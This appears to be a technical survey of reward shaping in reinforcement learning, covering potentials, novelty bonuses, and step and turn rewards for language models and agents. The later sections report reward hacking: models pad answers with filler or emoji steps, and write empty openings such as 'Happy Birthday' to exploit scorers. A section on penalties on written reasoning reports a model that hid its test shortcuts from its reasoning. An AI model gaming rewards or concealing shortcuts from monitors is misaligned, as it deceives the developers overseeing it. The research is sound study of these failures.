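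Bordelon and colleagues make the same distinction geometrically. When the potential was a multiple of the true value, learning speed and final error stayed about the same. When the potential turned the remaining target towards features with high variance, the error fell faster. So two potentials that look equally close to the true value can affect the same critic differently. The theory doesn't cover deep networks whose features change during training, and it describes the critic's accuracy, not the agent's exploration.

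### When a potential steers exploration

A potential can steer an agent that has not yet found a reward only if the agent acts on less than the full return. Consider an agent in the middle of a long corridor with γ = 0.99, a potential that rises by 0.1 per square, and an untrained critic that outputs 0. If the agent moves at random after its first step, generalized advantage estimation gives that first step the following expected advantage for going right over going left:

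| λ | Advantage of right over left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 |

At common settings of λ, the agent therefore learns to follow the potential. With full returns, it gets no guidance from the potential, because lower shaping rewards later offset the immediate shaping reward for moving right.

The potential's guidance is temporary even when λ is below 1. As long as the agent finds no task reward, the correct shaped value of every state is −Φ(s). A critic that has learned these values cancels the potential, so both directions look equally good. Q-learning loses the guidance in the same way. The potential therefore has to lead the agent to a reward before the agent's value estimates reach −Φ(s). In heuristic-guided learning, the guidance lasts as long as λ is below 1 because the heuristic changes the task itself. This change is also why the heuristic can trap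 the agent.

Early guidance can also be harmful. For the earlier lava example, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* predicts that shaping will increase deaths at the start of PPO training, because PPO learns from short sums of rewards.

A perfect potential does not guarantee faster learning with PPO either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used the exact optimal value as the potential in a trading game with a known solution, so the expected shaped reward measured how far each action was from the best one. Over five pairs of runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95 percent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain. The spread of the rewards per step also rose by about 75 percent, plausibly because random market movements change the value of the next state, which adds noise to the shaping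 reward that is unrelated to the agent's choice.

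## Shaping rewards that change during training

A fixed shaping reward can stop being useful before training ends, and it does not use what the agent or the designer learns along the way. Many designers therefore change F during training. They may fade it out until the agent trains on R alone, reweight it so that the helpful parts count for more, or learn it from data such as the agent's own value estimates. Some systems have a language model rewrite the reward code between runs.

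Each change to the shaping reward changes the values the agent is trying to learn. With potential-based shaping, raising a state's potential by 0.2 lowers the correct value of every action there by 0.2, so the agent has to relearn the values even though the actions' ranking stays the same. With any other kind of shaping reward F, the ranking can change too.

### Potentials that change over time

The original proof of policy invariance assumes that a state's potential never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption with the form

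F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Φₜ is the potential in force when the agent leaves s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential in force when it arrives at s′. Over two steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] = γ²Φ₂(s₂) − Φ₀(s₀)

The agent arrives at s₁ and leaves it under the same version of the potential, so the two terms for s₁ cancel. If each step instead used one version for both of its ends, the sum would contain an extra term:

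γ[Φ₀(s₁) − Φ₁(s₁)]

This term depends on s₁, and therefore on the agent's first action. Suppose the agent is on square 5 of the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to the square number divided by 10. During the agent's first step, the designer lowers the potential of square 4 from 0.4 to 0.1. If each step uses a single version of the potential, an agent that steps left gains an extra 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Stepping right is better by only 0.125 under R, so the extra reward makes stepping left optimal. With the correct pairing, the agent enters and leaves square 4 at a potential of 0.1 and gains no extra reward.

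According to Bahrpeyma, this result requires that the potentials stay within fixed bounds, that terminal states keep a potential of zero, and that each version of the potential use only information available when the agent reaches the state. If the potential depends on the agent's network weights or stored data, the proof covers a larger process that includes them, so it establishes a weaker claim than policy invariance in the original task.

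Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to a change in the initial value estimates. Their work addresses whether changing the potential is safe, not whether it speeds up learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that Devlin and Kudenko's experiments mainly used random potentials and did not show better performance.

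### Fading a shaping reward

The obvious way to fade a potential-based reward is to multiply F by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0. This breaks the pairing if the weight changes during an episode. An agent could climb to a high potential at full weight and leave it after the weight has reached zero, keeping the reward for the climb. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, which puts the weight inside the potential:

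F = γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s)

The error from the simpler form is often small. If the weight falls evenly over 100,000 steps and the potential is between 0 and 1, the error adds less than 0.001 to the return at γ = 0.99. Changing the weight only between episodes removes the error, because the potential is then fixed within each episode.

Fading is more useful for shaping rewards that are not potential-based. In the corridor without a step limit, a reward above 0.268 for each step right makes circling optimal. If this reward starts at 0.5 and falls evenly to zero over 1,000 episodes, circling stops being optimal after about 465 episodes, which leaves the agent about 535 to unlearn it. The fade needs to end early enough to leave the agent time to recover, but not before it can manage without the guidance.

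### Old rewards in a replay buffer

Algorithms such as DQN learn from a replay buffer of past transitions, so a stored shaping reward may come from an old version of the potential. Suppose the agent steps from square 5 to square 6 while their potentials are 0.5 and 0.6. The stored shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04. A later revision raises the potential of every square except the goal by 0.2. When the algorithm draws the transition again, the code could do one of three things:

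- keep the stored reward of 0.04
- update only the arrival potential, giving 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22
- recompute both potentials, giving 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.02

The half-updated reward can occur if the code saves Φ(s) with the transition but looks up Φ(s′) when it draws the transition. The table shows the result of applying each rule to all the old transitions. The last two columns give the return on R + F from square 5.

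| Rule | Step 5 to 6 | Step 6 to 5 | Walk to the goal | Pace between 5 and 6 forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Half-updated | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Fully recomputed | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.70 |

Half-updating makes pacing better than walking to the goal, so it brings back the loops that potential-based shaping removes. Under the other two rules, walking to the goal is better than pacing by 0.656, as it is under R alone.

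Bahrpeyma separates three aims that people often confuse: keeping the guarantee, keeping the rewards the agent originally received, and keeping the learner's target fixed. Storing the exact rewards achieves the first two. But a batch then mixes transitions from many versions of the potential, so the same step may appear once with a reward of 0.04 and once with 0.02, and the target drifts as new data replaces old. Full recomputation uses the same potential for every transition, so at any moment the agent faces ordinary fixed-potential shaping, but the original rewards are lost and the target moves whenever the potential changes.

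A designer can come close to all three aims by holding the potential fixed for a while and emptying the replay buffer before each revision, but this discards useful data. PPO avoids the storage problem because it has no replay buffer, but its value estimates still have to adjust as the potential changes.

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options. Full recomputation looks like a sensible default, since with it no revision changes the correct ranking of actions. Published descriptions don't always make clear which rule the code follows. For example, Müller and Kudenko periodically update a potential learned from camera images, but Bahrpeyma could not tell whether they recompute both terms or only one.

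### The agent's own value estimates as a potential

A designer who wants to use the optimal value as the potential doesn't know it in advance. Adamczyk and colleagues use the agent's current estimate instead:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

The constant η sets the strength of the shaping. If learning converges, the shaped value V′ of a state must equal its original value V minus the potential ηV′, so V′ = V / (1 + η). The final potential is therefore ηV / (1 + η). With η = 2, the correct values of the two actions on square 9 of the corridor fall from 1 and 0.81 to 0.33 and 0.14. The gap between them is still 0.19, but it is larger relative to the values, which may make the better action easier for a network to identify.

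Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the method converges when values are stored in a table and η is between −1 and (1 − γ) / (1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 the upper limit is only about 0.005, yet the best setting in their Atari experiments was about 2. The proof assumes a step size of 1, meaning that each update completely replaces the old estimate. They also show that, for a simple learner of state values, the method is equivalent to multiplying the step size by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, a step size of 1 would become 3 and overshoot badly, but a step size of 0.01 would become 0.03, which is still small enough to be harmless. This probably explains why large values of η can work in practice.

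The method was tested with DQN on 40 Atari games, using five seeds and six non-zero values of η. The median score rose from about 45 to 60 percent of human level. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10 percent in 21 games and fell in 6. The best of the six values was chosen on the same runs used to report the results, so these counts look better than they would on new runs. The learning rate was the same for every η, so part of the gain may come from a change in the effective step size rather than from better guidance.

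The code adds the shaping reward just before each update, so both potentials come from current estimates. DQN also keeps a delayed copy of its network to stabilize its targets. Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from such a copy, but Adamczyk and colleagues found that the rapidly changing main network worked much better. Neither choice helps an agent find its first reward, because until then its value estimates contain no information about the goal.

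### Learning how much of a shaping reward to use

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping reward that a designer has already written and learn how much weight to give it. The agent trains on

R(s, a) + z(s, a) × F(s, a)

The weight z can differ between states and actions, and it can be negative. Training alternates between two levels. The lower level improves the policy on the weighted reward, and the upper level then adjusts z to raise the task reward that the resulting policy earns. Adjusting z requires estimating how a change in z would change the policy. One version bases this estimate on the latest policy update, another carries the estimate through all earlier updates, and a third gives the weights to the policy as an input.

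The main tests used a version of Cart Pole in which the task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward added 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightened the pole. With a choice of two pushes, PPO without shaping kept the pole up for about 170 of 200 steps, and every shaping method came close to 200.

Hu and colleagues then reversed the shaping reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever the pole became straighter. Performance stayed low throughout training after adding this reward directly or converting it into a learned potential, a method whose claimed guarantee later turned out not to hold. The weights learned by their own method became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. When the agent could choose the strength of its push, two of the three versions of their method reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, and the third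 reached 130. A new agent that started with the weights from this test learned faster and did better than PPO alone, which confirms that the weights held useful information.

The method was less successful with random shaping rewards between −1 and 1. With a choice of two pushes, it reached about 150 steps. That was better than adding the random rewards directly but worse than the 170 steps PPO reached without shaping.

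A single weight for the whole task worked better than separate weights when the shaping reward F was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Separate weights worked better in another test, where F was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. A designer who suspects only that F has the wrong sign or size therefore has little reason to learn more than one weight.

These weights do not guarantee policy invariance, because z × F is generally not a difference in potential. Bahrpeyma found no method that both chooses its shaping reward by measured performance and preserves the optimal policy exactly. The upper level also needs differences in task reward to learn. Cart Pole provides them because a better policy delays the −1. In a task where every early episode earns 0, the upper level cannot detect a harmful F from those episodes.

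### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus is an intermediate reward for reaching states the agent has rarely seen. Designers can use it without knowing where the goal is, so they often choose it when task rewards are very rare. The simplest kind is calculated from the number of times the agent has visited each state. Random network distillation (RND) works with images. It trains one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and uses the prediction error as the bonus because the error is large for unfamiliar images.

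A bonus based on all past experience shrinks as the agent learns, but it can change the optimal policy in the meantime. But if the bonus rewards failure to predict what comes next, an agent can collect it forever by watching a screen of random images. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this problem, though agents trained with it in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

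*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studied a bonus of α / n, where n is the number of visits to a state in the current episode. The count restarts every episode, so the bonus does not fade over training. Delaying a goal reward of 1 by one step reduces the return by at most 1 − γ, so the bonus can distort the policy by making a detour worthwhile when α / n is larger than that. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, even a fourth visit to the same square adds 0.00625, while the delay subtracts at most 0.005.

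### Taking the bonus back

Their correction gives each bonus as usual and subtracts it on the last step of the episode. For a bonus F given k steps before the end, it subtracts F / γᵏ, so the discounted total is zero. At any point in the episode, the remaining bonuses and subtractions add up to an amount that depends only on past bonuses, which the agent can no longer change. The proof requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on later actions. RND meets the second condition, but a bonus for states from which the agent will have many options may not.

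The penalty that cancels the bonuses is deliberately delayed until the end. The agent takes a long time to learn about it, so it follows the bonuses early in training. But a large final penalty can also teach the agent to avoid finishing. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the penalty are both close to zero on average.

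Forbes and colleagues tested the correction in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the normalised version converged after 1.26 million training steps, compared with 6.07 million for the uncorrected bonus. After convergence, the normalised version took 51 steps per episode and the uncorrected bonus took 62. Agents with no bonus, or with the correction but no normalisation, almost never reached the goal. With a smaller bonus and γ = 0.99, the uncorrected bonus converged slightly sooner than the normalised version, and both were faster than no bonus. The statistics cover 16 parallel processes rather than separate training runs, so another seed could give a different ranking.

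The final penalty that cancels earlier bonuses becomes unmanageably large in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.01 given at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 229 at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that agents with this correction never scored in Montezuma's Revenge.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalises the method so that each bonus can be subtracted sooner. If it is subtracted one step later, the agent receives Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ / γ, which is equivalent to using Fₜ₋₁ / γ as the potential at time t. A one-step delay worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, but over ten runs the agents still scored significantly less than with the uncorrected bonus. Subtracting the bonus quickly keeps the corrections small but leaves little time for the bonus to guide the agent.

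Fading the bonus to zero halfway through training also failed there. Scores were good at first, then fell sharply as the bonus weight approached zero and never recovered, because the agents still needed the bonus to reach the rewards.

### Correcting only the harmful part

The 2025 paper's own method adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is better. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Suppose finishing has a task value of 1 and no bonus, while stepping back has a task value of 0.81 and leads to 0.5 in bonuses. Stepping back would then total 1.31, so the method reduces its bonus by slightly more than 0.31 to bring the total below 1. If the bonus were only 0.1, stepping back would total 0.91 and the method would change nothing. The method also raises the bonus for an action that is good for the task if its total would otherwise be lower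 than that of a worse action.

This correction doesn't require episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the algorithm never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Early in training the estimates are poor, and an agent that has found one small reward may undervalue every path that leads away from it. Correcting the bonus at that stage could suppress useful exploration, so one version phases the correction in gradually.

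Across 20 runs in Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus, but only the one with the gradual correction and a full-sized bonus was significantly better (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, given that three versions were tested. A version that started with half the usual bonus learned faster than the others, so some of the differences between methods may come from the size of the bonus rather than the correction.

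*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) takes a different approach and defines the potential over what the agent knows. The state then includes the whole history h of its experience, and the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

In the corridor, the potential could be 0.1 for each distinct square the agent has visited since training began. It never falls and cannot exceed 1.1. For ordinary reinforcement learning, Bahrpeyma reports a theorem about bounded potentials that never fall during training. According to the theorem, the policy learned with shaping eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal and stays there. Once the potential is near its limit, the remaining reward for new knowledge is too small to make up for the reward lost on a large detour.

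A stronger result holds for meta-learning, where training on many tasks produces a learning algorithm: shaping preserves the best possible algorithm if and only if it has this potential-based form. The theorem for ordinary learning doesn't limit how long the agent must wait. In the corridor the potential stops rising after eleven squares, but one that counts distinct camera images could keep rising for most of a training run.

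## Step rewards in training language models

A language model writes its answer to a maths problem one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer can be thousands of tokens long, but the model usually receives only one reward at the end, 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. This outcome reward creates the same problem as in the corridor example, on a much larger scale. Developers therefore sometimes add intermediate rewards for the steps of an answer. These rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second network that rates each step, and sometimes from a fixed rule, such as whether a tool call ran without an error.

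### Answers as episodes

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats writing an answer as a Markov decision process in which the state is the partial solution and each action adds a token. Other work treats a whole step, such as a line of working, as one action. If the model only writes text, the next state is the old text plus the new step. An agent with tools also receives search results or program output, which become part of the state. An action and the tool output that follows it make up a turn.

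Many developers train on outcome rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to the same question and measures how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same number, so training on a wrong answer with nine correct steps and one error makes all ten steps less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every number is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Step scores could separate the error from the correct steps and rank the eight wrong answers.

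### How developers label steps

A process reward model learns from steps labelled good or bad. People can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset that marks the correctness of each step in solutions to maths problems. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that collecting human labels for every step does not scale.

The automatic alternative is to cut an answer off after a step, let a model complete it several times, and use the share of completions that reach the correct result to estimate the chance of success from that point. This needs only the final answers to the training questions, but it takes a lot of computing. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers per question and 8 completions from each step in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. If each answer has ten steps, that is 1,280 completions per question.

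A step counted as correct if any of its eight completions succeeded. If each completion has a 10 percent chance of success, the step is labelled correct 57 percent of the time, and at a 30 percent chance this rises to 94 percent. The label therefore means that a solver could still reach the answer, which is also true after a step that merely repeats the question. The share of successes keeps more information but is noisy. If the true chance is 50 percent, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

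### Why adding up step scores leads to padding

Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a reward of 5 and added the score of every step, which could be up to 1. At 0.97 per step, six needless steps earn 5.82, more than the reward for a correct answer. The model can keep adding easy steps to collect more reward, just as an agent with a survival bonus can collect more by staying alive longer.

They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The outcome reward alone raised accuracy from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. With the step scores added, accuracy was only 11.2 percent after one pass through the training questions, and it fell further after that. One answer began with sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then continued with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20,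 but there were so many of them that the return reached 146.42.

The same kind of scorer works well for picking the best of several finished answers. The model doesn't learn from the scores in this case, so it can't learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues padded solutions on purpose and found that two common remedies, dividing the scores by the number of steps and applying a fixed penalty per step, could still rank the padded version above the original. Normalising the scores, another common remedy, only delayed the decline in accuracy, which was 29.7 percent after the second pass and 12.4 percent after the fifth.

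### Two repairs and a five-step example

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

Clip reward = min(score − η, 0)

Delta pays the difference between successive scores:

Delta reward = score of this step − score of the next step

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score under Delta, and the last step gets 0 because the outcome reward already covers it.

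Suppose an answer has five steps and η is 0.8. The table gives the undiscounted return from each step onwards, excluding the outcome reward. The last column uses ordinary potential-based shaping, where the potential is 0.7 for the bare question, the latest step's score after that, and 0 for the finished answer.

| Step | Score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
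| 1. Sets up the equation | 0.8 | 3.3 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 2. Simplifies it | 0.9 | 2.5 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3. Repeats step 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 4. Makes an arithmetic error | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 5. States the wrong result | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

With the plain sum, each extra copy of step 2 adds 0.9 to the return of the steps before it, but with any of the other rules it adds nothing. Clip alone penalises the first three steps as much as step 4 for the error, while the combination penalises only step 4.

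Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order. Both sums telescope, but potential-based shaping leaves only the score from before the step, while Delta leaves the step's own score, which depends on what the model writes. Delta therefore limits the distortion without preserving the optimal policy. A safe step with a score of 0.9 still has an advantage of 0.4 over an ambitious one with 0.5. A correct answer earns a reward of 5, so the ambitious step is the better choice only if it raises the chance of success by more than 8 percentage points.

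These are the results on MATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percent. Greedy means the model always writes the most probable token, and sampled means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Added to the outcome reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plain step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
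| Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with the outcome reward alone. The repairs clearly prevent the collapse, but the step scores add little once the repairs are in place. Gao and colleagues also tried an outcome reward model, a network that predicts whether the whole answer is correct. It made no difference (30.57 percent), probably because the training already used whether the answer was actually correct.

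### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should measure progress:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

A step that repeats the question makes no progress and receives a reward of 0. A good step in a failed answer still receives a positive reward, which encourages the model to try different openings.

If these are the chances of the model being trained, the reward adds no new information. A policy gradient already weights actions by how much better than average they are, so adding the model's own progress only makes the same update larger. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the answer from each step.

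The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model in training succeeds 10 percent of the time after a good step and 2 percent after a poor one. One possible prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any is correct. With K = 1, the gap between the two steps is 8 percentage points. With K = 20, it grows to 55 points, because the prover succeeds 88 percent of the time after the good step and 33 percent after the poor one. With K = 300, it falls to 0.2 points, because the prover nearly always succeeds from either. A prover weaker than the model can also work if it succeeds more often after the model's good steps than after its poor ones.

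The prover's chance of success is a potential, and progress is the undiscounted change in that potential from one step to the next. If the algorithm added up this progress over the rest of the answer, the sum would telescope and give the model no guidance on average. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, which lets the reward guide the model but gives up the guarantee of policy invariance.

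They tested the idea on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 6 percent higher than when training on an outcome reward model, and training was five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier automatic step rewards had gained only 1 to 2 percent over outcome reward models.

### Taking the lowest score

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out that people who use step scores to choose among finished answers usually compare each answer's lowest score, not the sum. Their method uses the lowest score in training too. The worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as their return, and later steps get 0. In the five-step example, the first four steps get 0.3 and the last gets 0. Padding an answer with extra steps can't raise its lowest score, so the return can't grow with the answer's length.

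Researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When the reward was the sum of the scores for each solution step, the run collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths tests was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. The reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem, so a model trained on the sum can learn to plan solutions without carrying them out.

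Using the lowest step score, the model reached an average of 49.3 percent without using any correct answers, compared with 48.3 percent for the outcome reward alone. Using both kinds of reward gave 53.3 percent, even though only a tenth of the problems came with a correct answer. On one of the tests, training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training on outcomes alone in about 30 percent as many training steps, not counting the work of building the scorer.

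The gain from combining the rewards is less solid than it looks from the averages. Accuracy on one test, AMC23, rose from 60 to 82.5 percent, which accounts for 4.5 points of the 5-point average gain. AMC23 has 40 questions, so the difference is nine questions. On the other four tests, the combination was ahead by an average of only 0.6 points. But it also beat the outcome reward on the two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

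Taking the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. At step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to write text such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The scorer processes an answer from left to right, so it gave these openings high marks without taking into account that no solution followed. Outcome checks can fail too. In a run with doubled step rewards, training collapsed at step 365, in only five updates, after the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct.

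### Spreading a final score over tokens

When people's preferences define success, a reward model scores the finished text, and there may be no steps to mark as right or wrong. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, divides that score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. If the score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they get 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The method needs no labels and almost no extra computing.

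Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the final score. A poor phrase in a good answer therefore gets a positive reward. *RED* (2024) avoids this by scoring the text after every token and rewarding each token with the change in score. A token that lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.9 gets −0.3. The changes add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The model cannot alter the prompt, so the ranking of complete answers stays the same.

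With either method, padding an answer increases the total reward only if it raises the final score. But neither method can correct errors in that score, because both only redistribute it across tokens. If the reward model favours long or flattering answers, the token rewards will too.

### Are step rewards worth their cost?

DeepSeek's researchers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts in the 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model trained mainly on outcome rewards. They gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the model being trained is likely to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. They still considered process reward models useful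 for ranking finished answers, but not worth the added computing in large-scale training.

The later experiments support the concern about exploitation, since training on step scores alone eventually failed even with the lowest-score rule. They also weaken the case for abandoning step rewards altogether, because checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems was enough to keep Cheng, Qiao and colleagues' main run stable. For maths problems with checkable answers, step rewards seem to speed up training more reliably than they raise final accuracy. Whether faster training saves money depends on the cost of the labels, which comparisons of training steps leave out.

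The argument is different for agents that use tools. Steps are easy to define because a tool call has a clear beginning and end. Their episodes are also long, and a failed one may contain many useful actions.

### Turn rewards for agents

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer questions that require a chain of searches, with up to 60 tool calls per episode. Their turn rewards need neither labels nor a trained scorer. After each turn, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the record of the episode so far, and the method computes how probable that copy finds the correct answer. The gap d is minus the average log-probability per token, plus a small constant. The reward for a turn is

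log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

Suppose the gap starts at 4 and four turns change it to 2, 2, 3 and then 1. The rewards are 0.69, 0, −0.41 and 1.10. They add up to 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so a useless search in the middle adds nothing to the total. Because the reward depends on the ratio, halving a small gap gets a larger reward than taking the same amount off a large one.

A search often returns only links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens a page two turns later. Each turn therefore gets a weighted average of the progress made in that turn and the next two. The algorithm multiplies this average by 0.2 and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome. Turns near the end get an extra share of the outcome.

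Before this averaging, the rewards are differences in a potential, but the potential does not return to zero at the end. An agent that finds the right evidence and then gives a wrong answer therefore keeps the credit for its searches. Tao and colleagues want that effect, but the nonzero final potential means the policy-invariance theorem doesn't apply.

They compared the method with three others, using the same starting models, training questions and tools. The table gives average percent accuracy on four web research tests.

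| Method | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

GSPO changes how the algorithm weights whole answers, and GiGPO compares actions that agents took from the same state. TRACE beat GRPO on all four tests at both model sizes, which is more convincing than a higher average alone. It also improved earlier in training. Tongyi DeepResearch, an outside system with 30 billion parameters, averaged 58.4 percent, but its developers may have used different data and training methods.

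Accuracy still depended on the weight of the turn rewards. In tests on the smaller model, a moderate increase raised accuracy on one benchmark from 33.6 to 35.6 percent, and the largest weight lowered it to 31.1. Looking too many turns ahead gave 28.9 percent, slightly worse than the 30.0 percent for the outcome reward alone. Each setting had a single training run, so the small differences could be due to chance. The method also requires a short, known answer, so it would be hard to apply to a task such as writing a report, where many different results are acceptable.

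GiGPO's low scores show that assigning credit more finely does not always improve results. A likely reason is that search agents rarely reach exactly the same state twice, so most actions have no others to be compared with. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) also compares actions from similar states, giving more weight to closer matches. It reports consistent gains, but only for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

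Other designs differ mainly in where the turn's score comes from. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes several:

- SWEET-RL trains a critic that can see information the agent doesn't have.
- TARL has a language model judge every turn.
- A hybrid design by Wei and colleagues uses exact checks for actions that a program can verify and a language-model judge for the rest. It did significantly better than either kind of reward alone.
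- ITPO derives turn rewards from outcomes without a separate reward model. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with trained turn-level critics at a fraction of the computing cost.

A turn can contain hundreds of tokens. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to estimate values for both turns and tokens. Each token gets the credit for its turn, adjusted up or down by how it compares with the other tokens in the same response. Agents trained this way performed better than those trained with methods that work at only one level.

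*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that most of this work evaluates agents by final success. Final success is the right test of the task reward, but it gives little evidence of whether an agent's intermediate decisions improved or whether it reached the same result with more wasted searches.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models generate written reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the task. If the grader has access to the reasoning, penalizing shortcuts also rewards the model for omitting them from its reasoning.

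Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The training run was small and was not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

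If the signs in the solutions measure shortcuts accurately, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. The comparison run suggests that the penalty is a likely reason the model left more shortcuts unmentioned, but one pair of small runs is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in other models.

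## Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers rarely get an intermediate reward right on the first attempt. They usually write a weighted sum of several terms, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change the terms or weights, and train again. Researchers jokingly call this process "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to automate it.

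Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92 percent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and 15 plotted a measure of performance. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. Fifteen had used someone else's reward, which may have reflected choices made for a different algorithm.

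### The advice to reward what, not how

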